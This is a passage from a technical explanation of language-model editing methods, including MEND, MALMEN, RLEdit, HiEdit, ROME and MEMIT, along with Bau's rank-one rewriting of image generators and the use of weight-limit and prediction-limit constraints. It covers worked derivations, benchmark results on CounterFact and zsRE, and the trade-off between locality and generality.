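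Mitchell and colleagues avoid this because the gradient for a single input vector u is just δuᵀ, where δ is the gradient at the matrix's output. For example, if u = (2, 3) and δ = (1, −2), the gradient is

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| δ₁uᵀ | 2 | 3 |
| δ₂uᵀ | −4 | −6 |

Both rows are multiples of u, so the matrix has rank one. The two vectors contain all the information in the gradient, which lets MEND process 20,000 numbers instead of 100 million.

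The editing network takes u and δ and returns new vectors ũ and δ̃. The edited matrix is

W′ = W − αδ̃ũᵀ,

where α is a step size learned for each layer. As with a plain gradient step, the effect on another input vector k is proportional to a dot product, here ũ · k. MEND can therefore improve locality by turning ũ away from vectors that occur in unrelated text, which a plain gradient step cannot do. The calculation runs separately for each token and adds up the results, so an edit to a longer text can have a rank of ten or even a hundred.

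Before training, the editing network returns its inputs unchanged apart from normalisation, so it starts close to an ordinary gradient step. Normalisation puts the inputs, which can differ by several orders of magnitude, on a common scale. On distilGPT-2, edit success fell from 0.86 to 0.27 when the editing network started from random weights instead, and to 0.02 without normalisation.

MEND follows the same training cycle as Editable Training. It makes a practice edit, measures the loss on a rewording of the edited input and the KL divergence on a random unrelated input, and backpropagates both. But training changes only the editing networks, so the language model stays unchanged until someone applies an edit. Training also doesn't require second derivatives, and it takes less than a day on a single graphics processor, even for a model with more than ten billion weights.

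### MEND on large models

Mitchell and colleagues compared MEND with fine-tuning on four large models: two GPT models and two T5 models that answer questions. Drawdown is the rise in perplexity for the GPT models and the fall in accuracy, expressed as a fraction, for the T5 models.

| Model | Edit success, MEND | Edit success, fine-tuning | Drawdown, MEND | Drawdown, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
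| GPT-Neo (2.7 billion weights) | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.057 | 0.195 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.031 | 0.125 |
| T5-XL (2.8 billion) | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.001 | <0.001 |
| T5-XXL (11 billion) | 0.89 | 0.87 | <0.001 | <0.001 |

MEND has a clear advantage on GPT-J, but on T5-XXL it leads by only two points of edit success. The GPT results also provide little evidence about editing facts, because each edit was meant to make the model continue a Wikipedia passage with ten tokens generated by a smaller model, and the "rewording" was the same passage with part of its beginning removed. For the T5 models, Mitchell and colleagues suspect that drawdown was low because the models had not finished learning to answer questions, so any edit also served as further training.

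KnowledgeEditor failed on all four models, with an edit success of at most 0.04. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that its rank-one adjustments cannot carry enough information for a ten-token continuation. This explanation fits its poor result on the same task with distilGPT-2, but not its failure on T5. The T5 task needs only short answers, and KnowledgeEditor had done well on it with the much smaller BART.

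### Failure on counterfactual facts

A learned editor depends on the edits it was trained on, and results on CounterFact showed this weakness. When Meng and colleagues applied MEND to GPT-2 XL, its combined score was 57.9, below plain fine-tuning at 65.1 and ROME at 89.2. Almost all edits succeeded (99.1), but the paraphrase score was 65.4 and the neighbourhood score 37.9. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model's output also placed the physicist Robert Millikan in medicine and sometimes still described Curie's work as physics.

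This version of MEND had been trained on Wikipedia passages, so Meng and colleagues also trained one on counterfactual facts. Its paraphrase score rose to 97.0, but its neighbourhood score fell to 5.5 and its combined score to 14.9. KnowledgeEditor showed the same pattern, with its combined score falling from 52.2 to 18.1. On zsRE, by contrast, training MEND on matching questions raised accuracy on rewordings from 65.3% to 99.3%, with no change in accuracy on unrelated questions.

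The likely cause is the same as for the Volkswagen Golf error. MEND's practice edits penalise changes only on random inputs, so it can learn to spread a new answer to similar subjects. Editable Training had also improved on difficult photographs when its practice edits resembled the real ones, but for facts, the examples that an edit should leave unchanged must be realistic too.

### Later learned editors

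Most work on learned editors since ROME tries to make them cope with many edits. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a 2026 survey, still treats them as one of four main approaches to model editing.

Tan, Zhang and Fu (2023), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Models via Meta Learning*, introduced MALMEN, which keeps MEND's editing network but combines edits differently. MEND adds up the changes for all edits. If two edits each need to change the output for the same vector u by d, their sum changes it by 2d. MALMEN instead looks for one matrix S that has nearly the right effect on every input vector, by minimising

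‖SU − D‖² + λ‖S‖²,

where the columns of U are the input vectors, the columns of D are the desired changes and λ limits the size of S. In the example, S changes the output by about d. With 512 simultaneous edits to a small GPT-2, 99.7% succeeded, compared with 52.2% when Tan and colleagues simply added the changes. They took the view of a weight matrix as a memory from ROME and MEMIT, so by 2023 the learned and the calculated methods had begun to merge. MALMEN edited up to 16,384 facts in GPT-J, but it still failed on reversed questions, such as which country Paris is the capital of. *PropMEND* (2025) adapts MEND to make new facts carry over to related questions.

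Successive edits cause a different problem, because MEND's editing network is trained only on the original model and every edit changes that model. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that such editors tend to fail after about 100 successive edits. The paper's method, RLEdit, trains the editing network on whole sequences of edits. After each edit, it measures the loss on the new fact, on several earlier facts and on unrelated text, and adds a penalty for large changes. At the end of the sequence, it backpropagates the total into the editing network. Li and colleagues describe this as reinforcement learning, with the negative loss as the reward, but it also extends Editable Training's rehearsal from one edit to a sequence. They report that RLEdit still worked after 20,000 edits, at 0.17 seconds each.

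*HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) added a second network that chooses which layers to change for each fact. In a test of 8,000 successive edits to Llama-3-8B on zsRE, the success rate was zero for MEND, 81.4% for RLEdit and 82.1% for HiEdit. Choosing the layers at random gave 80% to 81%, so the learned choice hardly affected success. It mattered more for unrelated questions, where accuracy was 48.4% with HiEdit and 30% to 34% with random layers. The unedited model had scored only 38.6% on these questions, so HiEdit's edits had also taught the model something about answering this type of question, and the score does not measure only how well its other answers were preserved.

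On CounterFact, HiEdit had a 66.5% success rate under the usual scoring, compared with 73.1% for AlphaEdit, which calculates its edits without a trained editor. Wang and colleagues argue that this scoring is too lenient with long answers. When they required the model's top prediction to be correct for every token, HiEdit led with 31.7%, compared with 27.9% for RLEdit and 11.6% for AlphaEdit. Accuracy on facts that should have stayed the same fell from 21.7% before editing to 10.8%. Another drawback is that HiEdit needs an editor trained for each model, a step that rivals such as *UltraEdit* (2025) aim to avoid.

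## Writing a fact into a language model with ROME and MEMIT

Unlike MEND and its successors, ROME and MEMIT need no trained editor. They calculate the change to a weight matrix with a linear algebra formula that Bau, Liu and colleagues derived for image generators in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020). David Bau later co-authored the ROME and MEMIT papers, so this part of model editing came from computer vision research on image generators, not classifier repair.

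### Turning domes into trees

One of the networks that Bau and colleagues edited was a StyleGAN v2 trained on photographs of churches. It turns random numbers into new pictures of churches, many of them with domes. They wanted to change the network so that it would generate a tree in place of every dome.

To do this, they treated one layer's weight matrix W as an associative memory, an idea from the 1970s. The matrix receives a vector k, the key, and returns the vector Wk, the value. In the generator, a key describes one location in the picture, and domes in different pictures produce similar keys. Later layers draw the value as a small patch of shapes. If all keys have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, the matrix

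W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

returns every stored value exactly, because the product of two different keys is zero. A matrix with N columns has room for only N such keys. With more keys, it can return the values only approximately.

Replacing domes with trees then means assigning a new value to the dome key while changing the other pairs as little as possible. The user copies a tree from one picture, pastes it over a dome in another and marks a few more domes as examples. The network needs no new training data, and each change takes about eight seconds.

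In 10,000 generated pictures, the edit turned 48.7% of dome pixels into trees, compared with 10.2% after fine-tuning all the weights. It also changed the rest of the picture much less, by 0.03 on a scale of perceived difference, compared with 0.31 for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the same single layer without the formula's restriction turned 41.3% of dome pixels into trees but changed the rest by 0.45, so the restriction mainly reduced changes to the rest of the picture. In a face generator, fine-tuning produced slightly more smiles than the edit but changed the area outside the mouth ten times as much.

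The same method also corrected a real defect in the church generator, which had learned to imitate the watermarks of stock photographs. Of 1,000 pictures it generated, 64 had visible text in the middle and 26 had it at the bottom. After one edit, neither kind of text appeared. Bau and colleagues ended their paper by suggesting that people would want to rewrite language models such as GPT-3 in the same way.

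### Snowy roads and false iPods

Santurkar, Tsipras, Bau and colleagues (2021) applied the update to image classifiers in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*. Each edit starts from two pictures, an original and a copy in which one feature looks different. In one example, the original was a photograph of a police van on a road, and the copy had snow covering the road. They took the keys from the snowy copy and the values from the original, so that the edited layer would respond to a snowy road as it had to a bare one. The calculation does not use the label "police van".

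Editing with this single pair reduced the classifier's errors on photographs of several other kinds of vehicle in snow, while fine-tuning on the same example did not help. The edit could have lowered accuracy on classes for which snow is a useful cue, such as skis. Of ImageNet's 50,000 test images, 246 contain snow. The classifier got three more of these wrong after the edit, and its accuracy on them fell from 92.27% to 91.05%.

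Santurkar and colleagues also edited CLIP, a network that matches images with text. CLIP classifies various household objects as iPods if they have a piece of paper with the word "iPod" attached. The researchers edited it to treat the written word as a blank area, again using one example, such as a teapot with the paper attached. The edit corrected all these errors in their test. Fine-tuning several layers also corrected many of them, but the model then associated the word "iPod" with the label of the fine-tuning example, recognised real iPods less well, or both.

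For a larger test, they used other networks to find features such as wheels in existing images and give them a new texture, such as wood. They edited each classifier with examples from one class, then tested it on other classes with the same altered feature. With three examples, the edits often removed more than 20% of the errors in these other classes. Fine-tuning corrected errors in the class used for training but usually caused more errors than it corrected in the other classes.

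The comparison somewhat favours editing, because the edit uses both the original picture and the altered one. Fine-tuning uses only the altered picture and its label, "car", which does not indicate that the wooden wheels are the problem. Part of editing's advantage may therefore come from the extra information rather than from the formula.

### Deriving ROME's update

Meng and colleagues applied the same view to the second weight matrix of a transformer's MLP layer. The key is the matrix's input vector, and the value is the vector the layer adds to the residual stream. Causal tracing led them to hypothesise that the key at the last token of "Space Needle" identifies the subject and that the value contains what the model has learned about it.

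Let W be the matrix, K a matrix whose columns are the keys already stored, and V a matrix whose columns are the corresponding values. The derivation assumes that W fits these pairs as well as possible, meaning that it minimises ‖WK − V‖², the sum of the squared errors. Setting the derivative to zero gives

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ.

ROME looks for a new matrix Ŵ that minimises the same error but also returns the new value v\* for the new key k\* exactly:

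minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk\* = v\*.

The standard method for such problems, Lagrange multipliers, introduces one unknown for each entry of v\*. If Λ is the column vector of these unknowns, the condition for the minimum is

ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ.

Write C for KKᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, and multiplying by the inverse of C gives ROME's update:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ.

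The change is a column vector times a row vector, hence the name Rank-One Model Editing. The requirement Ŵk\* = v\* then determines Λ:

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

The numerator is the gap between the wanted value and the one the layer currently returns, and the denominator is a single number.

For example, let W be the row (1, 1), and let C have 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For the key k\* = (1, 1), the layer returns 2, and the edit should make it return 5. Then C⁻¹k\* = (0.25, 1), the denominator is 1.25, and Λ = 3 / 1.25 = 2.4. The change is 2.4 × (0.25, 1) = (0.6, 2.4), so the new row is (1.6, 3.4), which returns 5. The change is larger in the second entry because the stored keys tend to be smaller in that entry.

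The stored values V no longer appear in the formula, so ROME can compute the edit without them. It needs only C, which Meng and colleagues estimate from the keys that occur when the model reads Wikipedia. The scale of C does not matter, because doubling C halves C⁻¹k\* and doubles Λ.

Bau and colleagues could not calculate Λ directly because the generator's layer applies further nonlinear steps after the matrix, so they found it by gradient descent, allowing changes only along C⁻¹k\*. The second matrix of a transformer's MLP layer has no such steps after it, so the formula applies unchanged.

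The derivation also doesn't need to assume that W is already the best fit, because minimising the change in the layer's outputs for old keys, whatever those outputs are, gives the same formula. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes MEMIT's closely related objective this way, with one term for preserving old outputs and another for memorising new ones.

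Gupta and colleagues also point out that estimating C is slow. The original MEMIT code collects about 44 million keys for each edited layer, which takes about 36 hours for GPT-J on one graphics processor. C has an inverse only if the sample contains as many linearly independent keys as a key has entries, which is 16,384 in GPT-J. Samples of about twice this minimum, less than 0.1% of the original size, gave nearly the same editing scores on GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. Llama2-7B needed about ten times the minimum for reliable results. Gupta and colleagues did not test whether smaller samples do more harm to the model's other abilities.

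### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

In GPT-2 XL, ROME edits layer 18 of 48. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME finds the key, finds the value and inserts the pair.

The key at the last token of "Space Needle" depends partly on the preceding text. Meng and colleagues therefore have the model generate short random texts, put each in front of the name and average the resulting keys:

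k\* = (1/N) Σ k(xⱼ + s),

where s is the subject's name, xⱼ is a random prefix and k(xⱼ + s) is the key at the last token of the name. The number of prefixes, N, is 50 in the main text of the paper and 20 in its appendix. Averaging helps moderately. Without prefixes, the combined score on CounterFact was 86.1 instead of 89.2, and adding much longer prefixes made almost no difference.

To find the value, ROME runs the model on the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of", again with random prefixes, and replaces the MLP layer's output at the last token of the name with a trial vector z. Gradient descent adjusts z to minimise

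(1/N) Σ −log P_z(Paris | xⱼ + p) + KL(P_z(· | p′) ‖ P(· | p′)).

Here p is the prompt, P_z gives the model's probabilities with z in place, and P gives its original probabilities. The first term makes "Paris" more likely. The second penalises any change in how the model continues another prompt, p′, of the form "Space Needle is a". The best z becomes v\*. The search takes at most 20 steps and changes no weights.

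The KL term is needed because the key identifies the subject but not what is being asked about it. After the edit, the layer returns something close to v\* wherever the name appears, including in sentences about the tower's height or age. The new value must therefore encode the Space Needle's new location, Paris, and still encode that it is a tower. Meng and colleagues call the loss of this kind of information "essence drift."

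The last step calculates Λ and adds the rank-one change to W. A key in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 entries and a value has 1,600, so W contains about ten million of the model's 1.5 billion weights. The whole edit takes about two seconds. KnowledgeEditor and MEND take about a tenth of a second per edit, but they first require hours or days of training.

Only this last step uses the exact formula. ROME still uses gradient descent to find what to write, but on one vector instead of the weights.

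### ROME's results on CounterFact

Meng and colleagues made 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL and 2,000 to GPT-J. The table compares ROME with the method that had the next-highest combined score on both models, fine-tuning with a limit on how much each weight can change.

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
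| | Limited fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |
| GPT-J | None | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 23.6 |
| | Limited fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | 68.7 |
| | ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |

Of the methods tested, only ROME did well on both rewordings and neighbouring subjects. In GPT-2 XL, though, the new answer's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 62.7 percentage points on rewordings, compared with 97.9 on the exact prompt. On zsRE, ROME succeeded in 99.8% of edits and left accuracy on unrelated questions unchanged, but it did worse on rewordings than versions of MEND and KnowledgeEditor trained on zsRE.

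The new fact can influence related statements in longer texts from the edited models. After an edit placed Liberty Island in Scotland, GPT-2 XL described Loch Lomond as part of the island's surroundings. Meng and colleagues also fine-tuned attention weights in a late layer to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then repeated the new location when given the original prompt, but when asked what the Eiffel Tower is, it still described the tower as a symbol of France in Paris. After the same edit with ROME, the model described the tower as a symbol of Rome.

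But the KL term did not always prevent essence drift. After GPT-2 XL was edited to name Microsoft as the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, it generated one text that described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. The larger GPT-J made fewer such mistakes.

Fifteen volunteers also compared texts from GPT-2 XL after ROME and after limited fine-tuning, for 50 different edits. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the inserted fact, but 1.3 times less likely to rate it as more fluent. This loss of fluency did not show in the paper's automatic fluency score, which was 621.9 for ROME and 621.4 for fine-tuning. The score measures only how varied the two- and three-word sequences are, so it detects repetition but not awkward or incoherent sentences.

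One edit changed the model's stored fact about Tirana's twin city to Shanghai. Given the start of a sentence about the language people speak in Tirana's twin city, the model edited with ROME produced disjointed remarks about the Chinese economy. The fine-tuned model produced smooth text about Albanians and a president called "Togrul Togrul". All three raters found ROME's text the most consistent with the edit and the fine-tuned model's text the most fluent. The fine-tuned model may have been more fluent partly because limited fine-tuning often fails to change the answer when the prompt is reworded, so the model writes much as it did before.

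### Solving for thousands of facts at once

ROME inserts one fact at a time. When Meng and colleagues applied it repeatedly to GPT-J, it worked well for ten facts but had begun to deteriorate by 32. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, therefore developed MEMIT, which inserts thousands of facts together. It no longer requires the new pairs to hold exactly. Instead, it minimises the total error over old and new pairs:

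minimise ‖ŴK₀ − M₀‖² + ‖ŴK₁ − M₁‖².

The columns of K₀ and M₀ are the old keys and values, and those of K₁ and M₁ are the new ones. The solution adds to the original matrix W₀ the change

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹,

where R = M₁ − W₀K₁ contains the gaps between the wanted and the current values, and C₀ = K₀K₀ᵀ summarises the old keys.

Unlike in ROME, the scale of C₀ matters in MEMIT because it sets the weight of the old pairs relative to the new ones. Meng and colleagues estimate C₀ by multiplying the average of kkᵀ over a sample of text by a constant λ, which they set to 15,000 for GPT-J. K₀K₀ᵀ is a sum over all old keys, so λ acts as the number of old keys, as though the layer already held 15,000 typical memories. A larger λ improved locality but made edits less successful and less general. The combined score was highest with λ around 10,000.

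The difference from ROME is easiest to see with a single new pair. If k is the new key, r is the gap and q = kᵀC₀⁻¹k, the formula reduces to

Δ = r(C₀⁻¹k)ᵀ / (1 + q).

ROME divides by q, while MEMIT divides by 1 + q. In the earlier example, q is 1.25, so MEMIT would close only 1.25 / 2.25 ≈ 56% of the gap, and the layer would return about 3.7 instead of 5.

MEMIT also divides the work among several layers, chosen by causal tracing. In GPT-J, these are layers 3 to 8. For each fact, gradient descent first finds a hidden state at layer 8 that makes the model give the new answer. The difference between this state and the current one is the gap that the six layers have to close:

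1. Layer 3 should supply one sixth of the gap. MEMIT calculates its change for all facts together and applies it.
2. Because this change affects all later layers, MEMIT runs the model again to find the remaining gap and the new keys.
3. Layer 4 should supply one fifth of what remains, layer 5 a quarter, and so on, until layer 8 should supply all the rest.

All six layers would contribute equally if each closed its share of the gap exactly, but the formula usually closes only part of each share, so later layers make up some of the shortfall. Meng and colleagues spread the change across layers because earlier research had found that edits are more robust when the weights change less. In their tests, editing more layers improved success, generality and locality, while editing late MLP layers or attention layers gave considerably worse results.

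### MEMIT's results at 10,000 edits

The next table shows scores after 10,000 CounterFact edits. The fine-tuning baseline penalises large weights. GPT-NeoX has 20 billion weights.

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Fluency | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | None | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622.4 | 22.4 |
| | Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 293.9 | 67.6 |
| | MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 618.4 | 23.1 |
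| | ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 589.6 | 50.3 |
| | MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 619.9 | 85.8 |
| GPT-NeoX | None | 16.8 | 18.3 | 81.6 | 620.4 | 23.7 |
| | MEMIT | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 | 606.4 | 82.0 |

MEND had almost no effect with so many edits, which is why its neighbourhood score was good. ROME's three scores of about 50 are what we would expect from a model choosing at random between the old and new answers. Fine-tuning scored second-best on CounterFact, but its very low fluency shows that the model could no longer write normal text. MEMIT lowered the neighbourhood score by about ten points, so its edits still affected many facts they should have left alone.

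On 10,000 true facts from zsRE, MEMIT answered 96.7% of the edited questions and 89.7% of their rewordings correctly, while accuracy on unrelated questions hardly changed. But with only a few edits, ROME generalised better than MEMIT, with slightly worse locality. Meng and colleagues attribute this to ROME's exact equality constraint.

The comparison does not test the two methods under the same conditions, because MEMIT inserted all the facts together while ROME inserted them one after another. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that MEMIT also damages neighbouring facts more and more when it edits GPT-J one fact at a time.

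The 10,000 edits took MEMIT 7.4 hours, ROME 12.3 hours, fine-tuning 29 minutes and MEND 98 seconds. Most of MEMIT's time went into finding the hidden states one by one, but several processors could do this in parallel. These times exclude training MEND and estimating the key statistics for ROME and MEMIT.

Meng and colleagues also used MEMIT for two practical updates to GPT-J. Adding the results of the November 2022 US elections made the requested answers more probable for every edited prompt and 94% of rewordings. Inserting the constellations of 289 stars raised the model's accuracy on them from 53% to 86%.

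### MEMIT on true-or-false judgements

In *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023) used MEMIT for a task much like classifier repair. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models to label statements such as "Soil absorbs oil" as true or false, then edited the models to correct their wrong answers. They also measured "relapse", the share of previously correct answers that became wrong.

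The original MEMIT did not work well here. It edits at the last token of the subject, but whether a statement is plausible also depends on the verb and the object. Gupta and colleagues therefore allowed edits at the subject, verb or object, and tried more ranges of layers. For GPT-2 XL, these changes raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 4.6 and 2.0 points on two validation sets.

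On separate test sets, the modified method scored about 11 points higher than the best fine-tuning baseline. One of the baselines had an advantage because its stopping point in training was chosen using its score on the test data. MEMIT can therefore repair errors in a classification task as well as insert facts, but where to edit depends on the task.

### Exact equality inside one layer

ROME and Sotoudeh and Thakur's provable repair both solve a constrained minimisation problem. Provable repair constrains the network's final output for every listed input, whereas ROME's equality constraint, Ŵk\* = v\*, applies only to one vector entering one matrix.

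That vector is an average over random prefixes, and no actual sentence needs to produce it. For a sentence with the key k, the edited layer adds only a fraction of the intended change:

(k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

In the earlier example, the fraction is 1 for the key (1, 1) and 1.05 / 1.25 = 0.84 for the slightly different key (1, 0.8).

Even if the layer returned exactly v\*, the model might not answer "Paris". The gradient descent that finds v\* stops after 20 steps, whether or not "Paris" has become the most probable answer. Later layers then process the value together with the rest of the sentence, and ROME does not constrain the result. MEMIT does not even guarantee that the layer returns exactly the target value.

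The two methods also limit side effects differently. Provable repair finds the smallest change to the weights of the chosen layer. ROME minimises the change in the layer's outputs for old keys. This comes closer to preserving the model's behaviour because it accounts for which keys occur in real text. But ROME averages the change over many keys, so the output for one neighbouring subject can still change considerably. The linear program in provable repair can include particular inputs as extra constraints, which guarantees their labels as well.

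Giving ROME the same kind of guarantee would be difficult because each prompt would need tens of thousands of inequalities, one for every token in the vocabulary except the target, and a change to an inner MLP layer does not affect the output linearly.

The missing guarantee made little difference for the exact prompt in Meng and colleagues' tests, because the requested answer became more probable than the original in nearly every edit. Edits failed more often on rewordings of the prompt, but provable repair would have guaranteed those only if someone had listed them in advance.

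## Limiting the side effects of a single edit

All inputs pass through the same weights, so an editing method needs a rule that keeps a correction from changing other outputs. The rule can limit the change to the weights, the change in the edited layer's outputs for typical inputs, or the change in the network's predictions on a control set. Only the last option directly limits changes in the network's behavior, but it takes the most computation and requires collecting a control set.

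| What the method limits | Examples | Data needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the weight change | provable repair, constrained fine-tuning | none for the edit itself, but some for choosing the limit | very little |
| Change in a layer's outputs | ROME, MEMIT | ordinary text | collecting keys once per layer |
| Change in predictions | Arachne, KnowledgeEditor, MEND | a control set | running the network on the control set many times |

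### A smaller change that does more harm

Suppose a layer's weight matrix W is the 2×2 identity matrix, so the layer returns every key unchanged. An edit should change its output for the key (1, 1) from (1, 1) to (1, 3). The layer has five stored keys, four equal to (1, 0) and one equal to (0, 1), so the matrix C that summarises them is diagonal, with entries 4 and 1.

The first output is already right, so only the second row of W has to change. The two numbers added to that row must sum to 2. The smallest change, measured by the sum of squares, adds (1, 1). ROME's formula, derived in the previous section, multiplies C⁻¹k\* = (0.25, 1) by 2 / 1.25 = 1.6 and adds (0.4, 1.6) instead.

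| | Smallest weight change | ROME |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the second row | (1, 1) | (0.4, 1.6) |
| Squared size of the change | 1² + 1² = 2 | 0.4² + 1.6² = 2.72 |
| Shift in the output for the common key (1, 0) | 1 | 0.4 |
| Shift in the output for the rare key (0, 1) | 1 | 1.6 |
| Total squared shift over the five stored keys | 4 × 1² + 1² = 5 | 4 × 0.4² + 1.6² = 3.2 |

ROME changes the weights more but disturbs the stored keys less in total, because it puts most of the change in the direction that is rare among those keys. It disturbs the rare key more than the smallest weight change does. ROME's advantage also depends on C describing the inputs the model will receive. If (0, 1) were the common key and (1, 0) the rare one, ROME's total would be 0.4² + 4 × 1.6² = 10.4, while the total for the smallest weight change would still be 5. ROME's formula gives the smallest weight change when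 C is the identity matrix, so minimising the weight change amounts to assuming that all directions are equally common among the keys.

To estimate C for ROME, Meng and colleagues ran the model on randomly chosen Wikipedia articles and collected 100,000 keys from tokens of all kinds, not only names. This requires no labels or list of facts to preserve, and the same C can be reused for every later edit to that layer. But some names, such as those of institutions in Ankara, appear so rarely in Wikipedia that their keys hardly influence C. The rule also limits changes only in the edited layer's output, and later layers can amplify a small change. AlphaEdit makes the rule stricter by removing the part of an edit that would affect common keys (null-space projection), mainly so that the model still works after many edits.

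### Limits on the weights

Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, first considered a limit on what the model forgets. Training would minimise the loss on the new facts while keeping the average increase in loss on all other facts below a small number δ:

(1/n) Σ [L(x′; θ) − L(x′; θ₀)] ≤ δ,

where θ₀ are the original weights and the sum runs over n examples of the other facts. Because enforcing this was too expensive, they replaced it with a limit on the weights:

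‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ δ.

They reason that the loss changes continuously, so it cannot rise much if the weights stay close enough to their original values. They got the most stable results by limiting each weight separately. If a weight starts at 0.300 and δ is 0.001, training can raise it to 0.301 at most, and the method cuts back any step that goes further.

They tested this constrained fine-tuning on BERT-Base, a transformer with 110 million weights that fills in missing words. Before the edits, the model correctly answered 50.5% of questions about 34,039 facts. They then changed 32 of those facts at once. When they fine-tuned only the last of the model's 12 blocks without the constraint, it learned 82.5% of the new facts, but its accuracy on the others fell to 1.1%. With the constraint, it learned 77.8% of the new facts and kept 43.4% accuracy on the others.

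Choosing the limit δ still requires a sample of facts that should stay unchanged. If δ is too small, the model learns little, and if it is too large, the limit has no effect. Zhu and colleagues chose the δ that gave the best average of the accuracies on changed and unchanged facts. They also tried including unchanged facts in the training, still with a limit on the weights. Accuracy on these facts rose to 46.5%, but accuracy on the changed ones fell to 74.3%, so the average was slightly lower. With 512 changed facts and a middle block, including unchanged facts even lowered accuracy on them, from 16.2% to 8.7%, probably because each training batch contained equal numbers of changed and unchanged examples, which gave far more weight to the few changed facts.

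De Cao and colleagues object that limiting how much the weights change does not necessarily limit how much the network's function changes. Networks are highly nonlinear, so a minimal change in the weights can alter the outputs for many inputs. Small changes can add up even within a single linear layer. A key in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 entries. If each were 1 or −1, changing every weight in a row by 0.0005 could shift that row's output by 6,400 × 0.0005 = 3.2.

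As described earlier, when KnowledgeEditor was trained with a weight limit instead of a KL limit, an edited question-answering model repeated fewer than half of its original answers. Similarly, an edited model that labels claims as true or false kept 45.1% of its labels on other claims, compared with 98.1% under the KL limit. A typical edit under the weight limit therefore reversed more than half of the labels it should have left alone.

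However, weight limits worked much better with ordinary fine-tuning in the same experiments. When De Cao and colleagues fine-tuned all layers of the question-answering model with Zhu's method, the model repeated 95.6% of its original answers, compared with 67.6% without a limit. Limits probably work better with fine-tuning because it stops as soon as the model gives the requested answer, while a trained editor can change the weights in any direction up to the limit. The experiments therefore show that a weight limit can help, even though it guarantees little. The limit also reduced the share of successful edits from 100% to 80.7%, and accuracy on machine-made rewordings from 97.8% to 76.4%.

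The CounterFact results for GPT-2 XL show the same trade-off. Limiting each weight's movement to 0.0005 raised the neighbourhood score from 40.4 to 70.3 but lowered the paraphrase score from 87.9 to 48.7. The limit may not have caused all of the change, because Meng and colleagues chose the layer separately for fine-tuning with and without the limit. In GPT-J, for example, they fine-tuned layer 21 without the limit and layer 0 with it.

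A limit on the size of an edit does not specify which inputs should share the new answer, so it can weaken the edit on rewordings as well as on neighbouring subjects. Locality does not require poor generality, since ROME did well on both in the same test. The limit also does not reliably preserve other facts about the subject. After constrained fine-tuning placed Liberty Island in Scotland, the model described the island as a campus with the University of Edinburgh's medical school.

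### Limits on predictions

Arachne's rule about predictions comes from automatic repair of ordinary programs. Tools such as GenProg generate a patch and then run tests that the program already passed, to check that it still works. Sohn and colleagues cite these tools as the model for the 200 correctly classified images in Arachne's fitness function, which serve the same purpose. The search has to repeat this check for every candidate. With 100 particles, up to 100 rounds and 201 images, one repair can require about two million classifications, although only the last layer's calculation differs between candidates.

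Software engineers call it a regression when a change breaks something that used to work. Companies that buy image classifiers often expect updates without any regressions, as Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*. They tried to meet this demand at Fujitsu with a relative of Arachne, on a classifier that sorts photographs of cars into seven classes. Their fitness function contains the terms

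N_patched / |I_neg| + α · N_intact / |I_pos|,

where I_neg is the set of misclassified images, I_pos is the control set and α sets the importance of avoiding regressions. An optional rule sets the whole score to zero if even one control image becomes misclassified.

They tried 66 combinations of settings and ran each ten times. Raising α caused fewer regressions but also corrected fewer images. For cars photographed from the front or back, some settings caused no regressions on the test images and slightly improved accuracy. For partly hidden cars, they could keep overall accuracy from falling but could not avoid regressions on individual images. When they tried to rule out all regressions on both training and test images, repairs typically corrected one image or none. Because they report the settings that broke the fewest test images, the regression-free results might not hold on new photographs.

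Surprisingly, doubling the control set from 500 to 1,000 images led to more regressions. Nakagawa and colleagues suggest that the larger set makes the penalty for each regression too small. With α at 6, breaking one control image lowers the score by 6/500 = 0.012 in the smaller set and by 6/1,000 = 0.006 in the larger one. If there were 100 misclassified images, correcting one would add 0.01. Ignoring the loss terms, the search would accept breaking one image to correct another only with the larger control set. This explanation is incomplete, because a repair that breaks 1% of all images would break about twice as many in the larger set, so the total penalty would be about the same. The comparison involves only one pair of settings, so the difference may also be partly due to chance.

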